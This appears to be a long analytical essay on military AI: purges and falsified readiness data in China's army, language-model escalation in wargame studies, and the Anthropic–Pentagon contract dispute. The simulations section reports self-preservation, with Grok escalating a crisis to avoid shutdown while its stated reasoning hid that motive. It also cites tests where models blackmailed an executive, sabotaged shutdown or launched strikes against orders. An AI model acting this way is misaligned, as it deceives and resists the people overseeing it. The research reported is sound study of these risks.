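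The newspaper is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, and its staff depend on the military for promotion, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026). Its articles therefore do not show what officers think. Lim accepts this and treats them as evidence of what the institution has been willing to authorize. He concludes that if AI is replacing commanders, someone is imposing this on the PLA against its stated position.

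That conclusion is doubtful, because Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so the stated position is officially his too. He may believe it, or he may find it useful for reassuring officers while he looks for ways to need fewer of them. The wording would also allow him to bypass them all, because a force of AI units that took orders only from him would still leave the final decision to a human commander.

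### How a false report becomes data

Lim's most original argument concerns what the purges do to the AI itself. It has four steps:

1. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear become afraid to report bad news.
2. They exaggerate their units' readiness, and headquarters stores the reports.
3. Developers train AI on these reports, or the AI consults them when it makes a plan.
4. The leader gets the same exaggerations back, but they now look like objective analysis.

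Suppose that 60 of a brigade's 100 vehicles work. If each of four headquarters adds five to the number before passing it on, the number that reaches the capital will be 80. If an AI system then plans an attack with 80 vehicles, the attack will begin with a quarter of them missing. The most frightened commanders are likely to exaggerate most, so an analyst couldn't correct every brigade's number by the same amount, and the AI might choose the worst brigade for the hardest task.

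Something similar happened in Vietnam, where there was no purge. The American army measured progress by counting enemy dead, and officers knew that a high count helped their careers. In a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, 61 percent of the generals who had served there said that the counts were often inflated. McNamara's analysts relied on such numbers, so their conclusions could be no more accurate. Purges give officers a stronger reason to misreport, since a Chinese officer who reports honestly may fear prison rather than a slow promotion.

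The Chinese leadership knows that units fake readiness. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to Lim. In the army's newspaper, about 340 of the articles Lim searched linked AI to the quality of its data, and the term for data fabrication appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that linked officers' fear of the purges to the data that military AI would use. He tried several sets of search terms, but they could have missed articles that only hinted at the problem.

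Lim suggests that military writers may not have noticed the connection, or may know that they cannot publish it because that would mean blaming Xi's campaign. The second explanation seems much more likely for a newspaper that praised the expulsions, as PTI's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports. Even if they have noticed it, Lim argues, an army that cannot discuss a problem in print will find it hard to fix. However, officers could discuss it in classified meetings without outsiders knowing.

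No one has yet shown that a Chinese military model has learned from false reports, though each step of the predicted mechanism is plausible.

### Reports and sensors

Lim expects the damage to be greatest in decision support, the kind of AI that a leader would want in place of officers. A system that recommends which brigades to send relies on readiness reports, supply records and personnel files, all of which people write. Officers' optimistic reports would not change what a system detects when it looks for ships in satellite images, because it relies mainly on sensors.

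An operation usually needs both kinds. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to American intelligence, some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel. A targeting system could correctly locate an American ship and then assign a missile that would not fly. Enemy decoys can also fool sensors. China's army has not fought a war since 1979, so it has few real battles to learn from. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) points out that China's AI simulations lack the chaos of actual combat.

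An AI-operated force might have less trouble with false reports than today's PLA. Sensors on a vehicle could measure its fuel and count its shells, without relying on an officer who might falsify the figures to protect his career. Lim's mechanism is most dangerous while AI writes the plans and frightened people still supply the information. Some of the danger would remain after sensors replaced their reports, because people would still build, repair and test the machines and could falsify the inspection records.

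### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In November 2026 Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's version is vaguer, saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

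Xi and Joe Biden had already reached a narrower and firmer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that both governments included the point in their official summaries.

Neither agreement specifies which humans, or how many. Bessent also said no major operation should begin "without a human being involved". One leader could satisfy that rule with a single order to thousands of machines. It might stop a machine from starting a war by itself, which is valuable, but it gives officers no part in the decision.

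### Whether the leader gains control

A leader would benefit from personally directing AI units because, if their training had worked, units loyal only to the leader would not stall an order, leak it or quietly defeat its purpose. If Johnson had commanded such a force, it would have hit only the targets he chose.

But one person cannot direct many units for long. If 500 units each needed one decision a day, a leader who worked 16 hours without a break would have less than two minutes for each. The leader would soon want an AI headquarters to make most of the decisions and pass on only the important ones. That headquarters would then choose what the leader saw, and the generals' power to do the same was one reason to bypass them.

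The leader would also lose people who could warn that an order will fail. Some analysts think Zhang Youxia told Xi that the PLA could not learn to fight as a joint force on a political timetable. If so, Xi removed a man who was giving him useful bad news, though the corruption charges may also be true. Lim reports that Joel Wuthnow expects the greatest danger in the late 2020s, when Xi will have better-qualified commanders but they will have less standing to argue with him if he becomes too optimistic about a war.

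AI could supply some of the missing objections. Xi might even accept a prediction of defeat more readily from a model, which has no faction and cannot seek his job, than from a general, who may look like a rival even if he is right. This is the best argument that AI would leave a distrustful leader better informed.

Getting candid forecasts from an AI model depends on the leader not altering it after an unwelcome answer. Zhang's removal took eight months from the announced investigation to his expulsion, and it drew international attention. Retraining a pessimistic model could take much less time, and people outside the project might never know. Engineers who had seen what happened to the generals might make the forecasts more optimistic without being asked, for fear of being punished themselves.

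## Organizational self-interest and the preference for attack in AI crisis simulations

Leaders who distrust their generals may hope that AI advisers will not share the generals' interests. Some of those interests are personal, such as a promotion, but armies also have organizational interests, which officers may pursue in good faith. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that such organizational interests lead armies to prefer offensive plans. If AI systems developed similar interests, their advice could also favor attack.

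Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises, and many of the models escalated, sometimes to nuclear war. Whether this resembles what Posen described depends on why the models escalated.

### Why an army may prefer to attack

Posen drew on organization theory, which holds that large organizations try to make their work predictable. Attacking makes war a little more predictable, because the attacker chooses the time and place and can carry out a rehearsed plan, while the defender has to react. An offensive plan also has advantages in peacetime. It usually requires a larger force, which justifies a larger budget, and it is complicated enough to discourage civilians from interfering.

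Posen compared this theory with balance-of-power theory, which predicts that civilians will take a closer interest in military plans as foreign threats grow. Between the world wars, Britain's Royal Air Force prioritized bombers, partly because a bombing force justified its independence from the army and navy. In 1937, with Germany rearming, the minister Thomas Inskip made the force prioritize fighters, which defended the country in 1940. Posen found that both theories explained part of the record and that balance-of-power theory did somewhat better.

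Before the First World War, civilians did much less to restrain their generals. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes how European armies convinced themselves that attackers had the advantage, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defense much stronger. The French general Ferdinand Foch even tried to prove mathematically that faster guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets each minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch ignored that defenders shoot from trenches at men in the open.

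Van Evera argues that this belief helped cause the war, because governments that expected the first blow to be decisive mobilized early and hid their plans. The German plan required an immediate attack on the Belgian city of Liège. Van Evera thinks that German officers concealed this from their own civilian leaders, who therefore did not make clear to other governments that German mobilization meant war.

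Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), traces the war plans to armies' interest in autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth. When French politicians wanted to rely more on reservists, for example, an offensive doctrine let officers argue that only a long-serving regular army would do. Critics dispute parts of this history. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* cites the argument that Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up Germany's plan, favored a counter-offensive if Germany had to fight on two fronts.

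### Kier's objection

In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier argues that armies have no built-in preference for attack and that each army's culture determines how it responds to the limits politicians set. In 1928 France cut conscription to one year. French officers believed that such briefly trained men could only defend, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. An army with different beliefs might have taught the same conscripts to attack.

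Kier also blamed French and British doctrine for the defeat of 1940. Porch replies in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that the two countries lost because they carried out their doctrines badly. That would weaken Kier's account of the defeat, but not necessarily the claim that culture shaped the doctrine.

If Posen is right that the preference for attack comes from the nature of the job, most AI models that do the job should acquire it. If Kier is right, the preference should vary with how developers train each model.

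### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of a single model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow human preferences, escalated most severely. It gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for one full nuclear attack.

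The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

These models are long out of date, and their escalation was easy to reduce. Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) reran part of the eight-country game with a small model that had little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800, telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Average escalation scores fell by 57 percent, and nuclear attacks stopped. Making the output less random cut the scores by up to 48 percent. They did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims.

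### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulation with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries were loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for minerals, a test of alliances and a feared first strike.

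On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move, and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

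| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

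GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them in all eight appearances and won 75 percent of the time. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it was restrained.

The deadline may not be the only cause, as Payne acknowledges, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming descriptions. In the first-strike scenario, both players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, the leaders faced the threat of imprisonment or execution. A human player might also have concluded that the designer wanted a nuclear war.

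The rules rewarded escalation as well. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numbers behind their options, but they could see who was gaining ground, so a model that escalated may have just been playing well. Posen's theory is about armies that prefer to attack even when defense would serve the country better, so a fair test needs crises in which attacking gives no advantage.

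### What happens when the game changes

Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) got a much more peaceful result by not assigning the AI players a goal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, and did so again after the designers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when Red had explicit instructions to settle the dispute on its terms.

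League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause escalation, rather than anything in the models. They ran each version only a few times and admit they cannot tell whether the earlier games stayed peaceful because they lacked a goal or because the models could choose their moves freely.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, used single questions instead of games. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In a crisis, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike significantly raised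 this rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Differences in study design help explain the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation with nothing to win, while Payne's models had many turns in which to use a weapon and faced an opponent that was usually escalating too. But when Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others.

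A simulation's referee can also cause escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model decides the outcome of each move, the players respond to its wording as what actually happened. Rivera and colleagues used a language model to describe the state of the world after each day, so the escalation in their simulation may not have come only from the players.

### Imitation or interest

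A model might escalate because it learned from texts in which states escalate. League and Dawson quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercion. Strategists have written far more about crises than about the calm periods between them.

Alternatively, a model might escalate to gain resources and freedom of action, because these help with almost any goal. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. It resembles Posen's mechanism, in which even officers who are not greedy or warlike want money and autonomy because these make it easier to do their job.

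The clearest evidence for imitation comes from an experiment that varied the language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in charge of a country that could destroy a defenseless rival and win at once. In one version, the country was certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of 30 runs in English, but in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent in Japanese.

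In one English run, Sonnet wrote that launching "eliminates all uncertainty", which resembles Posen's theory. But if the model had a steady interest in removing uncertainty, the language should have mattered little, and in Japanese it wrote about the moral cost of a strike, which the prompt did not mention. Touchent suspects that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims. But GPT-5.2 and several other models launched in nearly every run in every language. According to the prompt, their leaders expected them to win, so their launches fit either explanation.

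Jensen and colleagues' results also favor imitation as an explanation. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have drawn on what people write about each country, which may be sensible when advising that country.

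The models also nearly always answered no when Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should acquire nuclear arms. GLM and Gemini rejected arms-control agreements about 70 percent of the time, but this may not show a preference for unrestricted action. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a small sample of arms-control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

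These simulations do not rule out an organizational interest in AI systems, because the forces and territory at stake belonged to an imaginary country. The officers Posen described wanted more for their own organization. An experiment that tests for the same motive in an AI system has to offer the system something for itself.

### A crisis that keeps the AI in its job

In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told five models that they were ARGUS, an AI managing a crisis after a minor naval incident. They could either protest diplomatically or impose sanctions and mobilize, and the second option carried a 10 percent risk of war. All five chose the protest every time. Fitoussi then added that if ARGUS de-escalated, parliament would permanently shut it down that night and replace it with equally competent human diplomats.

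Four of the models still almost always chose the protest. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, and it kept doing so when the risk of war rose to 60 percent or the replacements were more competent than ARGUS. Its private reasoning mentioned staying in command in 93 percent of cases, while its public explanation cited the danger of removing AI oversight from the crisis. This is much like a government office exaggerating a threat to avoid closure.

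This is the closest match to Posen's mechanism in any of these experiments, but it comes from a single scenario described on a personal blog. The threat of shutdown was also so obvious that Grok may have been imitating the self-protective computers of science fiction.

Laboratory tests have found similar behavior. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The rates varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. By contrast, Anthropic found no sign of self-protection when its models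 broke into real systems in 2026. Current models can act to preserve themselves in tests, but most of those in Fitoussi's test did not.

### Models that prefer AI's work

Armies also protect themselves by favoring their own people's ideas. Something similar could happen in an AI-operated force even if its AI systems had no wish for power or loyalty to one another. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film picked the AI-written one more often than human judges did. Other studies have found that models tend to rate their own writing too highly. The likely cause is that the style is familiar.

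The effect could still be large in a headquarters where AI reviews proposals at several levels. Suppose a reviewing model picks the AI-written proposal 60 percent of the time when the two are equally good. A human proposal that has to win three such comparisons would succeed about 6 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent under unbiased reviewers. Money and authority would gradually move to AI systems, as if the systems had lobbied for them. A ministry could reduce the bias by having one model rewrite every proposal in the same style before another judges them.

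### What an AI force might still want

Replacing officers with AI would remove some of the interests that Posen and Snyder described. AI units would have no promotions to win and no traditional rivalry between army, navy and air force. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, Posen later argued that military organizations face uncertainty partly because their members have different motives and few chances to practice realistically. Using identical copies of an AI would remove most of the uncertainty about motives. But the copies would still have few real wars to practice in, and civilians could still change the budget or the orders.

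The preference for attack could also persist without self-interest, if developers train a planner only on how wars turn out. Suppose an attack would succeed 70 percent of the time. If the country waits, the enemy may come by any of four equally likely routes, where the defense would hold 90, 80, 70 and 20 percent of the time, or 65 percent on average. A planner scored on success in war will recommend attacking. But if there is only a 10 percent chance that the enemy will attack, a country that waits will be safe 96.5 percent of the time.

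Training on simulated wars could easily produce this mistake, because a simulation in which nothing happens seems like a waste of computing time. League and Dawson point out that wargames already give human players an unrealistic bias toward action. Developers could correct the bias by including many crises that end quietly if nobody acts, and scoring the planner on those too.

An AI headquarters might ask for more sensors, computing power and permission to act because these improve its results. Civilians setting its budget would find it hard to tell when further additions stopped being useful, and its vendor would have commercial reasons to support the request.

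Identical copies would also share any learned bias. Fitoussi asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery when the strike would kill as many enemy civilians as it would save at home. The model chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American, and it never mentioned nationality in its explanations. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. Present models thus differ from one another as armies with different cultures do, so Kier's theory seems to fit them better than Posen's. But an army's culture contains dissenters. When Inskip wanted fighters, he could find air force officers who wanted them too, whereas a minister whose force ran on one model might find that every copy recommended the same thing.

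### An experiment to tell the two apart

An experiment could distinguish an organizational interest from an imitated one by changing who benefits from escalation while keeping the country's stakes and the military odds the same.

| Change to the crisis | If the model seeks resources | If it imitates texts |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation brings the AI system more computing power | Escalates more | Little change |
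| De-escalation brings it the computing power | Escalates less | Little change |
| A separate human agency gets the computing power instead | Little change | Little change |
| Two water companies replace the two countries | Still seeks the resource | Changes with the vocabulary |
| The model reasons in another language | Little change | May change a great deal |

The second row is the most informative, because an interest in resources would make a model peaceful whenever peace brings it more computing power, while training on texts about war would not. Fitoussi did not test this reversal, or a version that threatened someone other than the AI with closure.

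A model might still imitate stories about power-hungry AI. The experimenters could guard against this by giving the resource an invented name and letting the model discover its use only by playing. A model that began to collect the resource after learning that it helped with the task would be seeking it for practical reasons. Because answers vary so much, researchers would also need about 290 runs of each version to distinguish reliably between escalation rates of 20 and 30 percent.

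A defense ministry could use the result to decide what to fix. If the preference is imitated, different training texts or instructions might be enough to correct it, as they largely were for Elbaum and Panter. If it comes from an interest in resources, new wording probably wouldn't remove it, and the ministry would have to ensure that the AI system gained nothing from a war it recommended. For example, the ministry could set the system's computing budget in advance and keep it the same whether the crisis grew or ended.

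## Private suppliers of force and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The company that sells an AI system to the military gains from a bigger military budget, though the system itself may not. Rulers worried about private suppliers of force long before they had career officers, usually because they expected the suppliers to betray them for money. In 2026 the United States government faced a more unusual problem when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and kept refusing when this put its contract at risk.

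### From mercenaries to contractors

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli warned rulers against mercenaries because a bad captain would lose the war and a good one might want the state for himself. Milan, for example, hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians in 1448, then made a deal with them and took Milan. Machiavelli wanted citizens to do the fighting instead, although the militia he had organized for Florence fled from Spanish troops in 1512.

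P. W. Singer's *Corporate Warriors* (2003) describes the modern private military industry, whose companies fight, advise armies, or supply and maintain what armies use. These companies want repeat business, so they have little reason to seize a client's capital city. Singer worried more that clients cannot see what they are paying for, and that a company can leave when a job becomes too dangerous. An AI vendor resembles the companies that supply and maintain equipment, except that its product may also write the war plan.

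In *The Market for Force* (2005), Deborah Avant separated three kinds of control over force:

- **Functional control** depends on whether the force fights well.
- **Political control** depends on who decides when and how to use it.
- **Social control** depends on whether its conduct fits society's values.

Hiring a company can improve one of these and weaken another. Avant argued, for instance, that contractors may give a government new abilities while shifting influence from the legislature toward the officials who sign the contracts.

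The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, did well on the first test and failed the second. It captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023, with enormous losses. The defense ministry then told such groups to sign contracts with it by July 1, but Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On June 24 his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down Russian aircraft and sent a column toward Moscow. Prigozhin called off the advance within a day, and died in a plane crash two months later.

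A supplier can affect a military operation without providing any fighters. Ukraine's army depended for communications on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022 Musk refused a request to extend coverage to the waters off Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His decision helped determine what Ukraine's navy could do, but it was not mutiny, because Ukraine had no authority over him.

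Kruck and Johansen describe a trade-off between a supplier's competence and the state's control over it. The best suppliers have other customers, and the state cannot easily replace their skills, so they can resist its demands. Strict controls may drive them away. With AI, even a small difference in quality could make a supplier hard to replace. Suppose a planning job has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 90 percent of jobs correctly, while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish about 74 percent correctly.

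### How the dispute began

Anthropic was an established supplier when the dispute began. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would choose and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon still granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

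The relationship broke down in stages:

- **Fall 2025.** While the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two above.
- **January 9, 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.
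- **February 24.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:00 on the afternoon of February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.
- **February 26.** Amodei refused publicly.
- **February 27.** President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
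- **March 3.** Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. On March 4, the day after the designations, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. It won in California in August but lost in the D.C. Circuit in September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The outcomes differ partly because Congress defined a supply chain risk more broadly in the later law.

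| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

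In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin also struck down the designation as arbitrary and outside the 2010 law. The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed copy, or see what the Pentagon typed into it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could impose these penalties.

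Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

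The majority also addressed the evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with deployed copies. It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the department cannot use AI that remains "trapped in amber". The majority's argument is better than Michael's because it does not require a secret off-switch, but it would apply equally to every other vendor.

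Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would become a security risk. Because she found that the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion, she did not address the free speech question.

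The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon acted against the company only after Amodei rejected the contract term.

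That timing explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even non-military business. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, and Lin had already blocked the wider ban.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Supporters of the request included former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive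 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The government's argument

The government's position follows from the civilians' right to be wrong. Nobody elected Amodei. A general may not refuse a lawful operation because he thinks it unwise, so it seems odd that a software supplier could rule one out in advance. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

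A commander also needs to know before a battle whether a system will work. Contract terms are often ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether an air defense system that fires without waiting for approval counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But even an offer of exceptions is little help to a commander facing incoming missiles.

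The government also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The executive's question alone made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. In Thayer's view, a company may decline the government's business, but a vendor that the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses.

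### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess military expertise. A supplier can refuse to approve its product for a particular use without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an aircraft maker can refuse to certify a plane for carrier landings.

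In the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026, its models attacked real computer systems while assuming they were in a simulation. The incidents support this argument, but they also support the government's claim that the models are unpredictable. If Claude can mistake a real company for part of an exercise, both sides have reason not to let it control weapons.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was different because it set the company's own judgment against the government's on a political question. Amodei feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but the company also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, made a similar argument in a brief supporting Anthropic. Officials can already buy some personal data from brokers without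 a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone. Better engineering would not settle whether the law should allow this.

Civilian leaders' right to be wrong binds officers, who have accepted a duty to obey. A company has no such duty outside its contracts, so this principle did not require Anthropic to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Hegseth told him there were many others to choose from, which weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto. A supplier's refusal is an inconvenience when there are other good suppliers, but could stop an operation when there are none.

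If the government could not do without Claude, invoking the Defense Production Act would have been more consistent than claiming that Claude was a threat. The government might have lost that case too, but it would have had to argue openly that it needed the product.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. The published terms limited autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but those limits rested mostly on existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It said it would provide its models through the cloud and keep control of its own safety software.

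In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this safety layer as "safety theater," though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. The arrangement may give OpenAI more practical power than Anthropic had, because a company that runs its own safety software might be able to block a request, whereas Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the restrictions in its contract. If so, the Pentagon became more dependent on its supplier, even though it got wording that recognized its authority.

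### A vendor compared with a mercenary company

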